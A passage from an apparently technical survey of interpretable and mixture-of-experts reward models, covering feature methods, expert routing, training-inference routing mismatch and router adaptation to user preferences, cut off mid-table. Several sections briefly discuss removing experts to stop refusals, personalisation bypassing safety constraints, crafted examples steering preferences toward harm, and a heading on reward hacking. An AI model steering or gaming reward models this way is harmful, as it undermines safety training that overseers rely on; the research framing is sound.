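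SparseRM performed well, but its choice of meaningful features probably explains little of that performance. It scored 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% on three tests of safety and truthfulness, and 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7% when random directions replaced the selected ones. The model also computes its score from inner products with the features' directions rather than from the features' activations, so a description of when a feature is active may not describe the number that enters the score. Because the final network can combine these numbers nonlinearly, the score is not a simple sum of the features' contributions.

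Movva and colleagues aim to explain the preference data, not an existing reward model. Their method, WIMHF, trains a separate autoencoder for each dataset on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses. Each autoencoder uses just 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A language model describes each feature, and a regression estimates how the feature affects a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. Refusing the request lowers that chance by 31 percentage points on LMArena, while informal language raises it by 7 points on Reddit.

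### Comparing features with experts

The features are a different kind of thing from the experts' topics. Wang, Mu and colleagues compared samples and found that SparseRM's features often concern punctuation, names or programming syntax, while SARM's concern whole responses, such as a step-by-step guide or a hallucinated answer. They attribute the difference to SparseRM's autoencoder having learned from individual tokens and SARM's from sequences.

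In their measurements on preference-700K, both SARM and WIMHF did worse than the regularised mixture.

| Model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 75.7% | 0.09 | 2.48 |
| WIMHF | 60.4% | 0.21 | −9.06 |
| Regularised mixture | 83.8% | 0.38 | 15.13 |

The researchers who proposed the mixture produced these figures, and the comparison favours it in several ways. The mixture's frozen backbone had already been trained as a reward model, while SARM's training starts from a general language model. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, a 4-billion-parameter SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of the 66.5 they list for ArmoRM. WIMHF uses text embeddings, which are unlikely to capture whether a calculation is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed mathematics and coding questions from their datasets. Preference-700K contains many of both.

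Specialisation is an odd test for a feature such as "uses emojis", which is one consideration among several and isn't expected to choose the better answer to a legal question. The test makes more sense for an expert, because an expert outputs a score that is meant to rank responses and can be checked for how often it is right alone. The removal test suits features better, and WIMHF outperformed the contribution method on it for both datasets. Removing a feature changed 7.19% of decisions on preference-700K and 8.94% on Reddit.

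Movva and colleagues report a mean fidelity of 0.33 across seven datasets, using their original version of the measure. They generate five descriptions for each feature and keep the one with the highest fidelity, which should raise the figure somewhat. They also warn that descriptions are incomplete, and that a feature may predict people's choices without causing them.

They did check the features against annotators' stated reasons, using a language model to judge whether any of the four active features matched the explanation given for each of 5,000 pairs. At least one matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. None of the mixtures has had a comparable test, partly because preference-700K and the Reddit data don't include annotators' reasons.

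WIMHF's descriptions also passed a practical test. The refusal feature suggested that LMArena voters often preferred unsafe answers to correct refusals, and that a reward model trained on their votes would learn the same preference. Movva and colleagues trained one, and it chose the right answer on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained the model. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant change in the other categories.

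## Experts inside the layers of a language model

Many large language models are themselves mixtures of experts, and a reward model that starts from one inherits its experts and routers. These experts are feed-forward blocks with top-k routing, a design meant to save computation. Fu and Xue add experts of this kind to improve a reward model, whereas pretraining shapes the inherited experts before any training on preference data.

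Some recent examples are generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a score. DeepSeek-GRM (2025) has a version with 16 billion parameters that starts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture, but its main version, with 27 billion, starts from Gemma 2, a dense model, meaning that every parameter runs for every token. NVIDIA's Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM starts from a Qwen3 mixture with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion run for each token. ArmoRM, MiCRo and the other linear-head mixtures described earlier all have dense backbones, so "mixture-of-experts reward model" can refer either to a mixture of heads or to a mixture inside the language model's layers.

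### A routing decision for every token

The router in each layer is a matrix P with one row per expert. The layer multiplies P by the token's current representation h to get one logit per expert. Top-k routing then selects the experts to run, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of their outputs, Σ π_e E_e(h).

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and every layer runs four of its experts on each token. Reading a 500-token response therefore takes 12,000 routing decisions. If the load were evenly balanced, each expert would process about 62 tokens. As in Fu and Xue's model, none of these experts scores the response.

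With a linear reward head, we can still trace part of the score to individual experts. The model adds each expert's output to a running total, and the head multiplies the final total at the last token by its coefficients w. Ignoring the normalisation just before the head, an expert that runs at the last token directly adds π_e w · E_e(h) to the score. *The Expert Strikes Back* uses this kind of calculation, called direct logit attribution, for next-word predictions.

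However, the formula doesn't count the contribution of an expert that helped to detect a factual error 300 tokens earlier, because that contribution reaches the last token only through later attention layers. The formula also doesn't apply to a generative reward model, which has no linear head because its score is part of the text it writes.

### Whether routing follows meaning

Researchers disagree about whether these experts have roles that people could name. A minimal requirement is that routing should depend on what a word means and not only on how it is spelled. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested this with 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, used in either the same sense or different senses. They counted how many experts the two uses had in common in each layer, then adjusted for chance:

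score = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap)

If a layer picks k of N experts at random, two selections share k²/N experts on average. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.25, and an observed overlap of 5 would score 0.61. The two Mixtral models in the study pick 2 of 8, so the expected overlap for each is 0.5.

In all three models, overlap was higher when the word had the same sense (t = 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1, 11.1 for Mixtral-8x22B and 7.8 for Mixtral-8x7B). The difference grew with model size, but Olson and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because DeepSeek-R1 has many more experts. The published version, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, adds a test that keeps the context fixed and replaces the word with a similar or dissimilar one. This test also gave evidence of semantic routing.

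Their claim that DeepSeek-R1's experts specialise in kinds of reasoning is much weaker. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's reasoning in a simulated laboratory and looked at which experts handled the words that activated a given feature. For a feature linked to "hypothesis", the same five experts (11, 15, 81, 89 and 90) handled all seven words listed. But the same five also handled "helps", "parameter" and "limitations", which the researchers listed under a different feature, so they may just be experts that this layer uses a lot.

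Routing can also depend on language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared each expert's average routing weight on Hebrew and English text. In a Qwen base model, 56.2% of experts favoured one language, while about a quarter did in a Nemotron model. The threshold for favouring a language was low (a relative difference of 0.1), so many of these experts are probably still used a good deal in both.

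*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* accepts that routing varies with content but denies that this shows the experts have understandable roles. The router is linear, so two tokens with similar representations must get similar logits:

‖P h_i − P h_j‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖h_i − h_j‖

The reverse doesn't hold, because tokens with very different representations can still get similar logits. Explaining the routing therefore requires explaining the representations, which is an unsolved problem in dense models too.

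One of the paper's experiments took solutions by 60 language models to 30 competition mathematics problems and compared which experts the solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, it identified the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work. Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as two solutions to different problems by one model. This matters for reward models because they often compare responses from different models, so a difference in routing could reflect the writer's style as much as the quality of the answer.

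Studying a backbone's experts only on prompts, without response tokens, can also mislead. When the researchers kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of gpt-oss-20b's last two layers, the model's prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but by much more on text that included responses, whether or not gpt-oss had written them.

### One role or many

*The Expert Strikes Back* gives the most optimistic account, concluding that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, completing chemical names or continuing patent documents. The researchers first tested how well single neurons in 12 models could detect each of 58 concepts, and neurons in experts did better than neurons in dense models. However, they used the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gave the mixtures an advantage from selection alone. OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the mixtures,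 has 1,024 experts to choose from, while a dense model has one block per layer.

They then labelled whole experts. For each one, a language model read the 20 passages where the expert had the largest effect, measured by π_e ‖E_e(h)‖, along with the words that its output made more likely. A second language model used the resulting label to decide whether the expert was active in 20 new passages, half of them positive. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of real positives found.)

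*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues instead that each expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated features. In one of its examples, a single expert handles both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. The paper suggests that such features can share an expert because they rarely occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other.

One study used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert, then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning. In the deepest layer tested, an expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 if features were assigned at random.

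Lasy and colleagues assume that if each expert had one domain, it would correspond to a single group. That seems too strict, since a subject as broad as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 groups. Still, the result is well short of one coherent subject, though clearly different from a random collection.

Their own descriptions draw on 45 features per expert. For each feature, a language model is given passages where the feature is active, some where the router selected the expert and some where it did not. The table gives F1 scores for predicting whether the router selected an expert, with 15 positive and 85 negative passages per expert.

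| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict "selected" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Method from *The Expert Strikes Back* | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| *RouterInterp* | 0.492 | 0.602 |

A method that scored above 0.8 in one paper scores below 0.4 in the other, partly because the papers use different proportions of positive passages. A classifier that always predicts "selected" has an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are positive. On gpt-oss-20b, one version of *RouterInterp* has an average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64. With equal numbers of positive and negative passages, its F1 would be roughly 0.72.

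The two studies also choose positive passages differently. *The Expert Strikes Back* uses those where an expert has its largest effects, while Lasy and colleagues use any passage containing a token that the router sent to the expert. Both accounts could therefore be right if an expert does one recognisable thing when its output is strongest and many unrelated things otherwise. A label based on the strongest cases would then be accurate for those cases but leave out most of what the expert does.

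*The Expert Strikes Back* also tested whether the labels predict when experts affect the output. A language model used the labels to write 20 test sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. In "the elephant in the room", for example, "the" should activate an expert that promotes "room". The expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the target word. OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts per token, so this mostly means that the router selected the expert, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. The result is therefore good evidence that the labels predict routing. The control adds little, because the experts were inactive on 80% of sentences written for other experts, while an average expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens anyway.

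The paper's evidence for narrow tasks over broad subjects is also less decisive than it looks. It groups the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measures how far the words that an expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers the difference is largest with 5,000 clusters. But dividing categories more finely can only reveal differences, never hide them, so we would expect a higher score with more clusters even if experts specialised in broad subjects. (The clusters are not exact subdivisions of one another, so this holds only approximately.)

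The right unit of analysis may be a group of experts rather than a single one. *Specialization through Collaboration* (2026) reports that specialisation emerges from experts that are active together across layers. *MoE Lens* (2026) finds some domain specialisation, but also that a small set of experts contributes most to the final predictions of the models it studied.

### Amplifying a subject's experts

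A more direct test is to strengthen the experts supposedly responsible for a subject and see whether the model gets better at it. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, first use gradients to find the tokens in a subject's questions that most affect the model's predictions. They call these domain-specific and the rest common. Each expert then gets the score

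P(expert | subject) × [ P(domain-specific | expert) − P(common | expert) ]

If the router selects an expert for 20% of mathematics tokens, and 60% of those tokens are domain-specific, the expert's score is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04. Do and colleagues multiply the routing weights of the highest-scoring experts by a constant, usually between 2 and 5, without retraining the model.

Amplifying a single expert improved all ten models tested, by 3 to 45%, on a sample of mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The models had between 3.8 and 120 billion parameters. In fuller tests on four models, amplifying a larger group of experts raised average accuracy in mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry by 1.5 to 14.5 percentage points.

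These gains don't show that the experts specialise in a subject. The score for each subject uses data from that subject alone, so an expert that handles important words in every subject would score highly in all of them. The main comparisons are with the original model, fine-tuning and another steering method, not with amplifying random experts. Some of the baselines also look faulty. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model scored 82.4% on physics but only 50.2% on chemistry, and all three interventions raised its chemistry score to between 78 and 80%. The interventions may have fixed a general problem, such as unfinished answers.

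Results for biology in gpt-oss-20b raise further doubts.

| Experts amplified | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.4% | 73.6% | 73.3% | 78.7% | 77.4% | 74.1% |

Amplifying the five or ten highest-scoring experts lowered accuracy, although it should have helped the most if they were the biology specialists. Do and colleagues also weakened the top 20 to a tenth of their usual weight, and accuracy was 77.0%, slightly above the original. Differences this small could be due to chance, and they don't clearly support the idea that these experts are especially important for biology.

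Lasy and colleagues make a related point about studies in which removing a few experts stops a model from refusing requests, or in which some experts favour a particular language. These results show that an expert is involved in a behaviour, but not that it does nothing else. Strengthening a supposed "safety expert" in a reward model's backbone could therefore also change how the model scores answers unrelated to safety.

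### Balancing load over millions of tokens

Large mixtures need balanced loads for practical reasons too, since experts often run on different processors and an overloaded one makes the others wait. One standard method adds an auxiliary loss,

α E Σ f_e P_e

where E is the number of experts, f_e is the share of token assignments that go to expert e, and P_e is its average routing probability. The loss equals α when everything is uniform and rises when the busiest experts also have the highest probabilities. Training can then lower it by reducing those probabilities.

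Bias adjustment balances the load across experts without sending a balancing signal through the network's gradients. The router adds a bias b_e to each expert's score when choosing the top k, but not when calculating the weights. After each training step, the system slightly lowers b_e for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Suppose a layer runs one expert per token and two experts score 0.40 and 0.35. A bias of −0.06 on the first reduces its score to 0.34, so the router picks the second. Models such as Moonlight and Trinity Mini use this approach.

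Neither method requires experts to have distinct roles. For example, a layer with four experts that runs one per token might process four documents of equal length, on medicine, law, code and cooking. The router could give each expert one document, or it could assign tokens in rotation regardless of content. Either way, each expert handles exactly a quarter of the load. Olson and colleagues cite studies in which mixtures with random routing performed about as well as those with ordinary top-k routing. Xu and colleagues treat load balance, specialisation by input and the quality of individual routing choices as separate properties.

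Balancing loads over too little text at once can even prevent specialisation. In the example, requiring equal loads within each document would rule out the division by subject and allow the rotation. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* gives a mathematical version, in which each token's representation is h_i = μ + ξ_i and μ is what all the tokens in the batch have in common. Under simplifying assumptions, an auxiliary loss that pushes towards equal loads makes Pμ, the contribution of μ to the routing scores, nearly the same for every expert, so μ no longer affects the routing. If the whole batch is about medicine, μ probably includes the subject.

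*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) studies expert specialisation with small models trained on text from known domains, because the domains in ordinary training data are unknown. It finds that the amount of text over which load is balanced across experts largely determines whether they can specialise, and that the same holds in models 35 times larger.

The router in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with an auxiliary balancing loss, suppresses the direction that representations share in deep layers, while the router in Trinity Mini does not. The balancing method may explain this difference, but the two models were also trained with different optimisers.

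### The same text, different experts

Developers usually generate text with one program and train the model with another. Both do the same calculations in principle, but they may add numbers in different orders, so rounding gives slightly different results. In a dense model, a tiny change in the input to a layer usually causes a tiny change in its output. Top-k routing can turn a tiny change into a large one, because if two experts are almost tied for the last of the k places, a rounding error can decide which one runs.

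Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routing differs between inference and training. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems using SGLang, a program for running models, and then processed the same text with Megatron, a program for training them. About 10% of routing decisions differed. For 94% of tokens, at least one layer chose a different expert, and the average was about six layers per token.

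They also compared the probabilities that the two programs gave to each token in about 20 million tokens of answers.

| Model | KL divergence between the programs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 0.00064 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture) | 0.00154 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with routing replay | 0.00075 |

The averages are small, but tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture as in the dense model. These differences matter in reinforcement learning because the update depends on how likely the policy was to generate each token. If the training program uses different experts from those that generated the text, it can miscalculate that probability and update experts that weren't involved. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, training with the common algorithm GRPO collapsed at step 120.

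Their solution, routing replay, records which experts the model used while generating the text and makes the training program use the same ones. The training program still calculates the weights from its own logits, so the router can keep learning. Suppose a layer runs two experts per token. The training program gives experts 1, 2 and 3 logits of 2.00, 1.00 and 1.01, but experts 1 and 2 ran during generation. Training would normally use experts 1 and 3, but replay makes it use 1 and 2, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

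Replay removed almost 90% of the mixture's excess divergence over the dense model, which suggests that routing caused most of that excess. Ma and colleagues report that replay prevented collapse, outperformed earlier remedies and slowed training by only 3.45%. Earlier remedies included reweighting tokens to correct for the mismatch and writing special code to make the arithmetic more consistent. DeepSeek later described a very similar technique, called Keep Routing, in its report on DeepSeek-V3.2.

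### Whether reward scores change

All of this evidence is about policy models. Ma and colleagues' main experiments used mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, so they didn't need a reward model. No published study seems to have measured how much routing differences change the scores of a reward model with a mixture-of-experts backbone.

Some effect on reward models is likely, because developers also train them with one program and run them at scale with another. Even within one program, the order of calculations can depend on how many other texts it is processing, so the same response could get slightly different scores at different times. If these differences are random, they should rarely matter for best-of-n selection, because they would mostly swap the ranking of responses with nearly equal scores.

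Small score differences caused by routing could matter more under GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses should all score 1.00, but routing differences change the scores to 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00. GRPO turns these into 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, so the policy gets a strong training signal from noise.

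A developer could measure the effect fairly simply by scoring the same preference pairs with both programs and counting how many rankings change. They could then repeat the test with routing replay to see how many of those changes come from the router.

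## Adapting the router to a new preference

Suppose a new user likes playful answers, but the reward model generally favours serious ones. Fine-tuning the whole model would probably require more of the user's choices than they will ever provide. If the model is a mixture and one of its experts already favours playful answers, a developer can use less data by freezing all the experts and retraining only the router to give that expert more weight.

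Adapting the router can change which of two answers the model prefers only if the experts disagree about them. If every expert prefers the serious answer, no set of weights will make the model prefer the playful one, and if the experts are duplicates, changing the weights the router gives them does nothing. Training for distinct experts might therefore make a reward model easier to personalise.

### The Hedge update

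MiCRo's second stage uses the Hedge algorithm, a standard method that shifts weight towards the experts with the lowest losses. For each of the user's preference pairs, expert k's loss is L_k = −log p_k, where p_k is the probability it gave to the user's choice. Shen and colleagues calculate a target weight

ω_k = π_k exp(−L_k / τ) / Σ π_j exp(−L_j / τ)

where τ is a temperature. They then train the router towards the targets by minimising the cross-entropy −Σ ω_k log π_k, which pushes the logit of expert k by ω_k − π_k. Here is one step with two experts, at two temperatures.

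| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current routing weight | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Probability of the user's choice | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| Loss | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| Weight × exp(−loss / τ), τ = 1 | 0.280 | 0.240 |
| Target weight, τ = 1 | 0.538 | 0.462 |
| Push on router logit, τ = 1 | −0.162 | +0.162 |
| Target weight, τ = 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Push on router logit, τ = 0.001 | −0.700 | +0.700 |

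At τ = 1, exp(−L_k) equals p_k, so the target is the same Bayesian probability ρ_k that appears in the gradient of MiCRo's mixture loss. The update then amounts to continuing the original training with the experts frozen.

Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which makes the update much more sensitive to small differences between experts. At 0.001, the update favours an expert that gave the user's choice a probability of 0.61 over one that gave it 0.60 by a factor of more than 10 million. The target therefore puts nearly all the weight on the expert that gave the user's choice the highest probability, and the router learns to predict that expert from the prompt.

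This can favour confidence over accuracy. Suppose expert A agrees with the user on 60% of pairs and always has a score difference of 4 in either direction, while expert B agrees on 90% but has a difference of only 1. At a very low temperature, the target goes to A whenever A is right and to B otherwise. A router that can't tell from the prompt whether A is right will learn weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A then contributes 2.4 points to every comparison and B only 0.4, so the mixture always follows A and is right 60% of the time. At τ = 1, repeated updates would move all the weight to B if the two experts' mistakes were independent.

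*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method, HyRe, which has no router. It trains an ensemble of heads on a shared backbone and gives each head a weight proportional to exp(−number of mistakes) on the user's examples. A head with two fewer mistakes than another gets 7.4 times its weight, and the weights are the same for every prompt. Lee and colleagues found that counting mistakes worked better than using log loss, because one unusual example can give a head an enormous log loss. Very low temperatures also hurt, since the weights collapsed onto a single head and extra examples hardly helped. A router spreads its learning over many prompts, so these findings may not carry over to MiCRo, but they are a reason to test it at a wider range of temperatures.

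### When the prompt states the preference

In their own tests, Shen and colleagues add a sentence to each prompt stating the criterion, such as a request for easy-to-follow instructions, so the router doesn't have to infer what the user wants. They train the router on 50 examples per attribute (450 in total for RPR and 250 for HelpSteer2).

| Heads trained on | Tested on | Single head | MiCRo with adapted router |
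|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 81.0% |

The large gain on RPR is again measured against a single head trained on contradictory labels. With heads trained on preference-700K, the gain is only 1 point. The prompt representation given to a single head also includes the criterion, so the head can partly adjust to the user without routing.

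MiCRo's router did not make full use of its heads. When Shen and colleagues weighted the RPR-trained heads by HyRe's method, using 16 labelled test examples per attribute, accuracy on RPR reached 89.7%. HyRe has an advantage because it uses separate weights for each attribute and is given the attribute that applies, while the router has to infer it from the prompt. On creativity, the router reached only 62.9%, although the best head scored 90.3%. Tripling the number of examples raised the router's accuracy to 66.7%.

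### Fifty examples of an unstated preference

Wang, Mu and colleagues ran a harder test on RPR. They took mixtures of 20 experts trained on preference-700K but not on RPR's attributes, and adapted a separate copy of the router to each of seven attributes with 50 examples. They used Hedge with τ = 0.001 and 10 passes through the examples, or about 20 updates in all. The table shows average accuracy after adaptation, with the gain in brackets. The last row is calculated from their figures, as explained below.

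| Model | preference-700K, Llama | preference-700K, Qwen | LMArena, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head, not adapted | 45.2% | 43.7% | 62.9% |
| ArmoRM | 42.9% (+0.6) | – | – |
| HyRe | 49.5% (+6.0) | 47.9% (+3.7) | 80.0% (+17.0) |
| MiCRo | 53.3% (+9.4) | 46.7% (+2.9) | 76.4% (+15.2) |
| Mixture with no added terms | 53.5% (+9.6) | 65.9% (+21.5) | 78.7% (+16.4) |
| SARM | 64.1% (+15.3) | – | – |
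| Regularised mixture | 72.1% (+25.8) | 80.2% (+36.1) | 79.2% (+21.8) |
| Single head, reversed where that helps | 72.6% | 75.3% | 76.3% |

In the first column, the regularised mixture gained 2.7 times as much as the mixture with no added terms, although both used the same architecture and adaptation method. Five examples were enough for a gain of about 14 points, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 examples.

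Most of the models started below 50%, which is worse than guessing, because Wang, Mu and colleagues used only seven attributes, most of which conflict with what the reward models prefer by default. Over the whole RPR test set, a model that doesn't know the criterion should score about 50%, since the criteria come in opposing pairs. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset, reports scores between 49% and 53% for models without the criterion.

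| Attribute | Single head | Regularised mixture, before | Regularised mixture, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 18.5% | 29.2% | 60.2% |
| Humour | 30.2% | 29.8% | 80.6% |
| Linguistic creativity | 31.7% | 30.8% | 74.0% |
| Storytelling | 34.2% | 40.0% | 68.8% |
| User-friendliness | 39.3% | 40.5% | 55.1% |
| Scientific rigour | 76.2% | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Factual accuracy | 85.9% | 78.9% | 83.6% |

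The single head strongly prefers the rigorous response to the creative one, so it scores well on two attributes and badly on the other five. (The prompts apparently didn't state the criterion. When they did, in Shen and colleagues' test, a similar single head scored 68.1% on creativity.)

A much simpler way to adapt would be to use the 50 examples only to decide whether to reverse the single head's choices for that attribute. Reversing them on the five weak attributes would give an average of 72.6%, slightly above the regularised mixture. Fifty examples would nearly always be enough to decide correctly, except perhaps on user-friendliness. A reversed reward model would be unsuitable for deployment because it would also prefer bad answers to good ones. But the comparison shows that much of the gain on RPR can come from reversing a default preference, without learning anything finer about the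 attribute. A router can't give an expert negative weight, so it can reverse a default only if the mixture contains experts that disagree with it.

The advantage of distinct experts also varies with the setting. With the Qwen backbone, the mixture with no added terms gained 21.5 points, over twice its gain with Llama, even though its experts still barely specialised. The regularised mixture gained 36.1 points and clearly beat the reversed single head. On LMArena, the default preferences are the opposite, and the single head scored 89.3% on humour and 25.4% on factual accuracy. HyRe finished slightly ahead of the regularised mixture, although the mixture gained more, partly because it started more than 5 points lower.

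ArmoRM's result is hard to interpret. Its accuracy didn't change on five of the seven attributes, so the update may have barely changed its routing weights. That would be a problem with the adaptation settings rather than with named experts.

### Simulated users

A single attribute doesn't capture a real user's mixture of tastes, so Wang, Mu and colleagues simulated five users with PersonalLLM, a dataset in which each user's preferences come from a weighted combination of ten reward models. They adapted each model to 50 of a user's choices.

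| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | 92.4% | – |
| HyRe | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| MiCRo | 93.5% | 92.6% |
| Mixture with no added terms | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| Regularised mixture | 91.6% | 94.1% |

Adaptation improved the regularised mixture by 2.5 points, putting it only 0.4 ahead of HyRe, and made the other two mixtures worse. There was little room for improvement because each pair contrasted the user's highest- and lowest-ranked responses, which even an unadapted model could usually tell apart. Wang, Mu and colleagues suggest that HyRe's simplicity helps when data are scarce. It has 20 weights to set, compared with roughly 400,000 parameters in the router.

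Another approach is to prepare a model for adaptation during training. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions, and a user's weights are the same for every prompt. Each training round adapts the weights to a few of a user's choices, tests them on other choices by the same user, and adjusts the starting weights and the shared functions so that the next adaptation works better. Training gives more emphasis to users whose preferences are hard to learn. This method trains directly for adaptability, which the regularised mixture gets only as a side effect, but it requires data that identify which user made each choice.

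### Training a policy on the adapted scores

Wang, Mu and colleagues tested whether better accuracy on preference pairs leads to better responses. They adapted the regularised mixture to creativity and, separately, to scientific rigour, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against each version for 1,000 steps of GRPO. For comparison, they trained another policy against the unadapted mixture. A language model judged the policies' responses to 200 test prompts.

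| | Adapted policy wins | Unadapted policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| More creative | 53.0% | 45.5% |
| Better overall, creativity test | 52.5% | 45.5% |
| More scientifically rigorous | 52.0% | 44.5% |
| Better overall, rigour test | 52.5% | 45.0% |

The results favour the adapted policies, but the evidence is weak. A lead of 53.0 to 45.5 is 106 wins against 91, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The judge also favoured the adapted policies by nearly the same margin on overall quality, so its preference may reflect general quality rather than creativity or rigour in particular.

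### Safety and the limits of inspection

A user's preferences can conflict with safety. Wang, Mu and colleagues warn that a model fitted too closely to one person could bypass safety and fairness constraints or reinforce addictive use. They also warn that readable preference patterns could expose sensitive information about the user. Lee and colleagues add that someone could supply examples designed to steer the model towards harmful preferences.

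The clearest evidence of harm comes from fine-tuning models for individual users, which, unlike reweighting, can teach them preferences that no frozen expert holds. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models personalised this way could lose up to 20% on safety and reasoning benchmarks. Lee and colleagues compared fine-tuning with HyRe's reweighting on data about helpfulness and harmlessness. Fine-tuning for helpfulness cut accuracy on harmlessness from 52.2% to 32.6%, while adapting HyRe for helpfulness left it at about 51%. However, 51% is barely better than guessing, so HyRe had little safety judgement to preserve.

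Shen and colleagues propose testing each head on safety data and disabling any that favour unsafe responses. If all the remaining heads score the safe response in a pair higher, adapting the router cannot reverse the model's choice. But distinct experts will rarely be unanimous. If 20 experts each scored the safe response higher 90% of the time, independently of one another, they would all agree on it for only 12% of pairs. The router relies on disagreement between experts to fit a new user, and the same disagreement can also let it fit a harmful preference.

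A safeguard outside the mixture wouldn't depend on the experts agreeing. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for "bounded personalization", in which individual preferences can vary only within safety constraints that apply to everyone.

Developers can also inspect how adaptation changed the routing weights. For each of three attributes, Wang, Mu and colleagues report which expert's weight rose most. For factual accuracy, it was the expert that handled requests to summarise or extract information from a text. For teaching value, it was one that handled requests for advice and feedback. The researchers consider these associations plausible, but it's easy to find a plausible link after seeing which expert's weight rose. For "innovativeness", it was one described as handling questions with a factual error, a logical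 fallacy or an absurd premise.

That expert might play along with strange ideas, which could look innovative, or it might correct them. In a separately trained model, *Beyond Routing Weights* found an expert that favoured correcting false premises over accepting them. If the expert plays along instead, a user who asked for innovative answers could end up with a model that rewards accepting false claims. The weights can't show which it does, because the expert's description covers only the prompts it received before adaptation. Afterwards it also helps to judge other kinds of prompts, where its preferences may be quite different. A log of weight changes could still alert a developer to an unexpected change, but to find out what the expert now rewards, the developer would have to look at its contribution contrasts on the new user's pairs.

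## Misrouting and reward hacking

A router can be confident, use all its experts about equally and still favour the wrong ones. The clearest example is the mixture of five experts that had the highest specialisation on the Reddit data. Wang, Mu and colleagues compared the experts' accuracy with the weight the router gave them for each category of question.

| Questions | Expert with the most weight | Most accurate expert | Accuracy of mixture | Difference from single head |
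|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Academic A (36% of weight, 65.8% accurate) | Fiction (24%, 69.5%) | 70.5% | −7.1 |
| Professional | Professional (55%, 67.4%) | Fiction (25%, 68.8%) | 70.3% | −4.4 |
| Cooking | Cooking (68%, 68.4%) | Cooking | 66.4% | −0.4 |
| Fiction | Fiction (51%, 68.3%) | Fiction | 71.3% | +0.8 |

On academic questions, the fiction expert was the most accurate but got less weight than an academic expert that was right less often. Wang, Mu and colleagues attribute most of the mixture's lost accuracy to this mismatch, which they think arises because the academic and professional categories are so varied.

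The pattern fits that explanation. The academic category combines seven subforums, from physics to philosophy, and the professional one combines six, including law, medicine and car repair. Cooking has two and fiction has one. The router only has to recognise one forum to route fiction questions well, but for academic questions it has to learn which expert suits each field, with fewer examples of each. If the training data have the same proportions as the test data, they contain about 5,800 pairs from the fiction forum but an average of 2,100 from each academic one.

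The sparsity term probably makes this worse, because it rewards confident routing even when the prompt doesn't show which expert is better. Suppose the router can't distinguish between two kinds of question. On the first kind, which makes up 60% of the questions, expert A gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.9 and expert B gives it 0.3. On the other 40%, these probabilities are reversed.

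| | A 0.7, B 0.3 | A 1, B 0 |
|---|---|---|
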